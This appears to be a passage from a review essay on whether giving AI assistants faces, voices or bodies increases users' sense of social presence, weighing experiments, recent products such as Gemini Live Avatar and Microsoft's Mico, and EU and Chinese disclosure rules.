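*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) varied a character's behaviour while keeping its looks the same. Eighteen people in virtual reality talked to Alex, a character run by a large language model, who took about two seconds to reply. During the wait, Alex did nothing unusual, said something like "Hmm", made a thinking gesture such as tapping his fingers on the table, or had a loading symbol above his head. People found Alex more lifelike and socially present when he made the gestures than when he had the loading symbol.

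With only 18 participants, the size of the difference is uncertain. The loading symbol may also have lowered presence as much as the gestures raised it, by reminding people that they were waiting for a computer. Either way, something other than the face changed how present the same character seemed. Arora and colleagues suggest that Nowak and Biocca's realistic face did badly because people expected more of it than it delivered.

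### Newer evidence on realistic faces

Graphics have improved a great deal since most of these experiments. In *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies from the previous ten years, with 2,343 participants. They sorted the figures into low realism (cartoons and sketches with exaggerated features), medium realism (roughly human proportions but less detail) and high realism (human proportions and detailed skin). They used a network meta-analysis, which can estimate the difference between two levels partly from studies that compared each of them with the third.

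People found highly realistic figures more attractive than medium- or low-realism ones. They also trusted them about 0.55 standard deviations more than low-realism figures, though the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.09, so the true difference could be almost nothing. They trusted medium- and low-realism figures almost equally.

This pattern doesn't match any of the three curves, because trust stays level and then steps up only near the human end. Looser and Wheatley's blended faces similarly began to look alive only when they were about two-thirds human. For a designer, making a cartoon face moderately more realistic would be wasted effort unless the result was highly realistic.

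Tao and colleagues also ranked medium realism as the most eerie, as Mori would have predicted, but this ranking may be due to chance. Only five studies measured eeriness, and no difference between the levels was significant.

Tao and colleagues left social presence out of their analysis because they thought voice, movement and the task affect it too much to isolate the effect of appearance. The analysis also has no condition without a face. It therefore leaves open whether a realistic face feels more like company than a simple one, though its results favour realism for attractiveness and perhaps trust.

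In *How do people respond to computer-generated versus human faces?*, Miller, Foo and colleagues (2023) include how people interact with the faces as well as how they perceive them. Human faces seemed more human-like than computer-generated ones, made better first impressions and were easier to remember. But the quality of interactions did not differ significantly between the two, nor did how people looked at the faces or how much they copied their expressions. Making a face look less human may therefore have little effect on how people behave towards it.

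People in these studies still rated the human faces as more human-like, so the results do not show what happens when a generated face passes for a photograph. On Mori's curve, such a face should have crossed the valley, and any remaining mismatch would be in the agent's voice or behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving the same talking agent a photorealistic generated face, a cartoon face or two dots and a line, and varying whether its gaze and replies are well timed. If unmet expectations cause the peak, bad timing should reduce presence most with the photorealistic face and least with the two dots and a line.

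## What a face adds to AI assistants that already talk

Many of the machines in older experiments could do little more than follow a script. Current assistants converse fluently, often aloud, so they give strong social cues even without a face. A face might add to the effect of those cues, or it might change nothing because people are already responding socially.

Park and Catrambone (2021), in *Social Responses to Virtual Humans*, compared characters that had a face, a voice or both. Their university approved the work in 2008, so the characters were probably much cruder than current ones. The characters followed a script and could not converse.

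### An observer with a face, a voice or both

In the first experiment, 108 students solved anagrams, mazes and arithmetic problems. One of the harder problems was to decide whether 51 − 19 is divisible by 4. Each student worked under four conditions: alone, near a human observer, near a virtual human, and near a shape rotating slowly on a screen. The virtual human had a face, a voice or both, and seemed either neutral or happy, making six versions with 18 students each. Students heard or read that the observer was there to find mistakes in the tasks, not to study how students solved them.

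The table gives the change in how long students took compared with working alone, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean they were faster. The figures for the virtual human combine all six versions.

| Task | With a virtual human | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| Easy anagrams | −0.37 | −0.49 |
| Hard anagrams | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Easy mazes | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Hard mazes | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Easy arithmetic | −0.47 | −0.47 |
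| Hard arithmetic | 0.84 | 1.26 |

Students worked faster on easy tasks and slower on hard ones when they had company, which is the usual pattern of social facilitation. The rotating shape did not have this effect, even though the researchers had introduced it as an observer too.

The voice-only version is the most surprising. It introduced itself aloud and then apparently stayed silent, so students neither saw nor heard it while they worked. Any response they had to it was to an observer they only remembered hearing.

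Park and Catrambone concluded that a face and voice together had a stronger effect than either alone. They compared students' times near each neutral version of the virtual human with their times near the human observer. The times differed significantly on one of the six kinds of task when the virtual human had both a face and a voice, on four when it had only a face, and on five when it had only a voice.

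That is weak evidence for their conclusion. With 18 students per version, a real difference from the human could easily miss significance, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have needed about 384 participants. They also don't report comparing the version with both cues directly with the others. Some of the figures look wrong too. On easy arithmetic, they report a significant difference between the voice and the human observer, but give its size as −0.003 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Belpaeme's failed attempts to replicate older findings on social facilitation are another reason for caution.

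### When two cues do no more than one

A face could combine with a voice in several ways. Suppose that people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they feel they are with an assistant, and that these are the average ratings:

| | No face | Face |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Voice | 4.0 | ? |

The numbers are invented. The face adds 0.5 points to an assistant that only writes, but what it adds to one that talks depends on the missing number:

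- If it is 4.5, the cues are additive, because the face adds the same 0.5 points whether or not there is a voice.
- If it is 4.0, the cues are redundant, because the face adds nothing once there is a voice.
- If it is 5.2, the cues strengthen each other, perhaps because the lips move in time with the words.
- If it is 3.4, the cues interfere with each other, perhaps because the face and voice don't match.

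Researchers measure this with the interaction between the cues:

interaction = (both − voice only) − (face only − neither)

The interaction is 0 for additive cues, −0.5 for redundant cues, 0.7 for cues that strengthen each other and −1.1 for cues that interfere with each other. A company whose assistant already talks needs only the first bracket, which is the difference between both cues and the voice alone. Testing whether the voice has made the face redundant requires all four numbers in the formula.

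Park and Catrambone's second experiment adapted Nass's politeness experiment to compare a human tutor with virtual tutors that had a face, a voice or both. Eighty students learned geography facts from one of these tutors, then rated the tutor either when the tutor asked them to or on a paper questionnaire.

Students gave higher ratings when they answered to the tutor itself than when they answered on paper. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations for a face alone, 0.52 for a voice alone, 0.54 for both and 0.73 for a human. The face and voice therefore look redundant, since having both made students no more polite than having one.

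However, every tutor in the experiment had a face, a voice, or both. Nass's students were polite to a computer that had neither, so the face and the voice may not have contributed anything. The estimates are also very imprecise. With ten students per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of these gaps only if that difference was about 1.8 standard deviations or larger.

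Students gave the tutor with a face and a voice higher overall ratings than the one with only a voice, whether they answered the tutor itself or filled in a paper questionnaire. Park and Catrambone describe this as an additive effect on social responses. But since the ratings were also higher on paper, students probably just found the tutor with a face more appealing and weren't being more polite to it.

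### A robot body with a better or worse voice

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger sample of 785 people, who watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Each person saw Otto as either a speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four male voices: an old-fashioned synthetic voice, a newer AI-generated one, a human actor's, or a distorted version of the actor's.

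The robot had lights for eyes and a mouth, a simpler face than that of Park and Catrambone's character. Its eyes brightened and its mouth pulsed when it spoke. The speaker had a logo and a ring of lights that also pulsed in time with its words.

Viewers found the distorted voice unpleasant, so the team based its main conclusions on the other three voices. Neither the voice nor the body significantly affected how much viewers trusted Otto. With about 300 people per body, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of about 0.23 standard deviations, so a large effect of the robot's body is unlikely, at least in this video. But Otto always did what the woman asked, and viewers may have judged it mainly on that.

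The voice clearly affected how human-like Otto seemed. On a five-point scale, the AI-generated voice scored 0.30 points higher than the old-fashioned one, and the human voice 0.41 points higher. Voice also affected how likeable and how alive Otto seemed, while the body affected neither. The robot scored 0.10 points lower, not higher, than the speaker on human-likeness. Viewers may have compared a robot with a head to a person, whereas the speaker left them free to imagine whoever the voice suggested.

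Other experiments have had conflicting results. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which talking robots seemed more human-like than voice-only assistants. They also cite one by Kim and Im in which people thought an intelligent chatbot without a body was more human-like than one with a badly designed appearance. A face may help only if it is good enough to match the voice.

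The robot and the speaker differed in their whole bodies, so the video can't isolate the effect of the face. Viewers also only watched Otto talk to someone else. But the result suggests that a company would increase human-likeness more by improving a poor synthetic voice than by putting the speaker inside a robot.

### Company without anything to look at

*Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* tested whether people need to see an assistant to feel that it is present. The study gave a language model a body that people could hear through headphones but not see. Twenty-four people sat in the middle of a room and had four three-minute conversations with the assistant on everyday topics, such as the best show they had watched recently.

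The voice seemed to come from a particular place and move around the room in two of the conversations, and sounded like an ordinary phone call in the other two. In one conversation of each kind, people also heard the agent walk about, type, pour water or flip through a book. The headphones left their ears open, so these sounds mixed with the real sounds of the room.

Giving the voice a location and adding the sounds each increased co-presence, the feeling of being with the agent. Co-presence was highest when the agent had both, so the two cues were roughly additive. The agent had no visible face or body in any condition. Thirteen of the 24 participants said the moving voice made the agent seem more present in the room, and four described turning to look at it.

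The sounds increased the sense of company, but people liked the agent less when they heard them. They also felt that they and the agent gave each other less attention and understood each other less well. Conversations were about 20 words shorter, from an average of around 400. These reactions make sense if people treated the agent as somebody in the room, because a colleague who typed and poured water while asking about your holiday would be present but would not seem to be listening. Giving the voice a location did not significantly reduce liking.

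A face on a screen also gives a voice a location. Some of what people attribute to a face may come from knowing where to look, which a small light next to the loudspeaker could also show them. An experimenter could test this by adding a face to a voice that people already hear from a fixed place.

It is less clear whether a stronger sense of presence affects people's lives. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, cite a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two voice modes. The mode had no significant effect on how lonely people were or how much they socialised with real people. The trial did not include a visible figure, so a face could still have an effect. But anyone who expects a face to reduce loneliness would have to explain why a voice did not.

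People can also become attached to an assistant without a face. Hamada and Gu describe research on how users reacted when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people. After the changes, users were more negative, and they more often described the change as a loss and demanded the old version. Replika has an animated character, but ChatGPT has no face. Its users' sense of loss is not conclusive evidence of social presence, since people also complain when a company removes a feature from a spreadsheet.

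### A robot that notices what you are wearing

A visible figure's looks may matter less than what it can show about the person in front of it. In *How to express social presence*, Sievers and Russwinkel (2026) had 32 people talk about fashion with two Pepper robots, which have a humanoid body and a face. A language model wrote the robots' replies, and each conversation lasted two or three minutes.

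In the first conversation with each robot, it could only speak and listen. In the second, one robot, Charlie, also took a picture every four seconds and mentioned what it saw, such as the person's clothes. The other, Kim, mentioned something it remembered from the first conversation. The face stayed the same, so the experiment tested what sight and memory added to it. After each conversation, people rated seven statements about social presence from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings for Charlie:

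| Statement | Speech only | Speech and sight |
|---|---|---|
| It was really paying attention to me | 3.13 | 3.84 |
| It was responding to me personally | 3.41 | 3.84 |
| Someone was really listening to me | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| I was dealing with a living being | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| I was talking to a real person | 2.22 | 2.41 |
| All seven statements | 2.73 | 3.00 |

Only the increase in attention remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is also the least surprising result, because a robot that comments on your scarf has plainly noticed it. People can agree that the robot was paying attention without feeling more strongly that someone is with them.

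The conversation with sight always came second, so people may have rated Charlie more highly because they were more used to it. But Kim's average rating rose only from 2.68 to 2.74 between the two conversations, which suggests that familiarity had little effect. With 32 people, the experiment could have missed modest effects of both sight and memory.

Charlie's overall rating is more informative than the increase. The robot had a face, a body, gestures and a language model, and it could see the person it was talking to, yet its average was 3.0, the neutral point of the scale. People gave the lowest ratings to the statements about a real person and a living being. The gestures were random, and ones that matched the conversation might have helped. Still, adding a face to an assistant that talks fluently does not guarantee a strong sense of presence.

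### How to test a face on a real assistant

Neither the travel assistant videos nor the audio study put a face on an assistant that people already used. Hamada and Gu argue that researchers still need to test the effect of adding a visible body to a voice assistant, and they built a tool for this called Deskmate. It picks up the audio from a service such as ChatGPT or Grok and moves an animated character's mouth in time with it. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no character, a still one, or one whose mouth moves, while the AI's voice and software stay the same.

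Hamada and Gu have not yet measured whether Deskmate's character has any effect. Since Deskmate can run in participants' own browsers, researchers could realistically recruit the roughly 150 people per group needed to detect an effect as large as the average in Yee and colleagues' meta-analysis.

The results would still need careful interpretation, because adding a face can change the conversation. Suppose that people who see a face ask the assistant more personal questions and get warmer answers. They might then report more presence because of the answers, even if the face itself made no difference to how they felt. Hamada and Gu call the overall difference the total effect. To measure the direct effect of the face, researchers could play everyone the same recording, but then nobody would be having a real conversation.

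A company deciding whether to add a face would care about the total effect, since its customers would have real conversations with the assistant. A psychologist who wants to know whether seeing a face creates a sense of social presence would care more about the direct effect.

Deskmate's character also responds only to the AI's voice, so it can move its lips while the assistant talks but cannot nod while the user talks. In earlier experiments, presence increased most consistently when a character seemed aware of the other person, so results from Deskmate may underestimate the effect of a responsive face. But Deskmate can draw the character with ordinary web page code, so a researcher could presumably use two dots and a line as the face. A circle that pulsed with the voice would be a good control, because it would move as much as the mouth without being a face.

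Such an experiment could also measure how much people disclose. Wang and Dow (2026), in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, expect presence to increase from text to voice to a visible figure. They warn that people in a discussion led by a visible AI might speak less freely and worry more about how they appear. They base this on earlier research and did not run an experiment. If they are right, a company that adds a face to encourage users to open up could make them disclose less.

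### What companies have chosen

Companies have made very different choices about faces. In September 2026, Google launched Live Avatar, which gives its Gemini model a moving face generated during the conversation. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe it as adding "near real-time visual presence". According to McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human*, the avatar matches its lips and expressions to speech in 97 languages and is available only to business customers. It could, for example, check a guest into a hotel while talking with them about something else.

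Google has commercial reasons for adding a face besides creating social presence. MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026) quotes Google's aim of giving companies "distinct visual identities to fit their brand". A hotel chain could want a recognisable face for the same reason it wants a logo, even if the face doesn't make guests feel any more that they are with someone.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave the voice mode of its Copilot assistant an optional character called Mico, which Newsday (2025) described as "a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or flame". Microsoft said that Mico listened, reacted and changed colour, "making voice conversations feel more natural". Research on mismatched faces and behaviour would support this combination of a simple face and responsive behaviour.

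Mico lasted less than a year in Copilot's voice mode, which continued without it. Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, reports that Microsoft retired Mico as a core feature in August 2026 while merging its Copilot apps, and compares it with Clippy and other Microsoft characters that did not last. Begeek's *Mico perd sa place dans Copilot Voice et rejoint Learn Live* (2026) adds that Mico became a tutor in Learn Live, a part of Copilot.

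Mico's removal is poor evidence about whether simple faces create social presence. Users might have felt its presence and found it annoying, or Microsoft might only have wanted a simpler app. To find out whether the face had this effect, Microsoft would have had to show Mico to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. Comparing people who chose to switch it on with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who like a machine's company would be more likely to turn it on.

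Other voice assistants have no face. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, emphasise speed and reliability, and promise developers voice agents that respond "at the speed of conversation". Hamada and Gu describe OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, which can listen and speak at the same time, so it can handle interruptions and the small sounds people make to show they are listening. Better timing could give a voice some of the responsiveness of a nodding face, so a face would add less.

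Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* reported that conversations in Gemini Live, the assistant's voice mode, were five times longer than text ones. People may choose voice for different tasks, such as practising for an interview, and they tend to use more words when they speak than when they type, so the longer conversations may not mean that people enjoy the company of a voice without a face.

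Makers of AI companions give them a body more often than makers of general assistants do. Hamada and Gu mention the animated characters that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025 and a 5.5-inch desktop hologram that Razer announced in January 2026. A companion's maker has more reason to pay for a body than a company whose users want quick answers, but the sale of these products does not show that a body makes them better companions.

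### Laws on human-like AI

The main transparency duty in the European Union's AI Act covers text-only chatbots as well as lifelike avatars. Article 50, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, whether or not it has a face.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The exception would not cover a video avatar that could pass for a call-centre worker, but it might cover a speaker with two dots and a line on the front, because hardly anyone would mistake it for a human. The simpler face could therefore exempt its maker from the duty, even if people still respond to it socially.

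Another duty in the same article does depend on realism. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An avatar copied from a real employee could meet this definition, but a cartoon blob could not.

China's internet regulator took a different approach in draft measures published in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating, and that interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video. Providers would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final version may differ.

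Whether the draft covered a service depended more on the relationship the service offered than on its appearance. It would cover a text-only companion that interacted emotionally, but might not cover a lifelike avatar that only reported train times.

Realism is a sensible trigger for a rule meant to stop people from mistaking a program for a human, since a realistic face or voice makes that mistake more likely. It is a poor trigger for a rule meant to limit emotional dependence or undue influence, because a rule that applied only to realistic faces would not cover assistants without one. Users reacted to the change from an older ChatGPT model as a loss although it had no face, and students were as polite to a tutor with only a voice as to one that also had a face.

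Regulators could consider what a system does, such as whether it remembers the user, expresses affection or discourages them from leaving, rather than whether it has a face. The evidence that minimal faces influence people is weak, and a law covering every device with a drawn face would include toys and kitchen timers.

### Whether an "AI" label would weaken the response

A label can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but most people who open one already know it is a program. For them, the label may have little effect if they respond out of habit or are playing along with a character.

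Park and Catrambone's first experiment is some evidence that labeling an assistant as AI would not remove people's social response to it. They introduced the virtual human as an artificial intelligence, and students still showed social facilitation. The label might have weakened the effect, though, because no comparison group saw the virtual human without that description. The human observer slowed students down on hard arithmetic more than the virtual human did, but that could be because a real person was in the room.

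A label might also change what people report without changing how they behave, as beliefs about who was in control did in the meta-analyses of agents and avatars. Users who saw the label might say the assistant felt less like company but still confide in it or follow its advice. A regulator who tested the label only with a questionnaire would then overestimate how well it protected people.

The timing of the label could also matter. People absorbed in a conversation can forget a notice they saw at the start, whereas a reminder in the middle interrupts them. A label that appeared while the assistant was talking might reduce presence, as the loading symbol may have done in Arora and colleagues' virtual reality experiment.

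Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people an assistant with or without a face, and with no label, a label at the start or a reminder every few minutes. They would need to measure how much social presence people report, what they disclose and whether they follow bad advice. If the reminder reduced reported presence but didn't change what people disclosed or whether they followed bad advice, it would have changed how they described the assistant without making them more careful with it.
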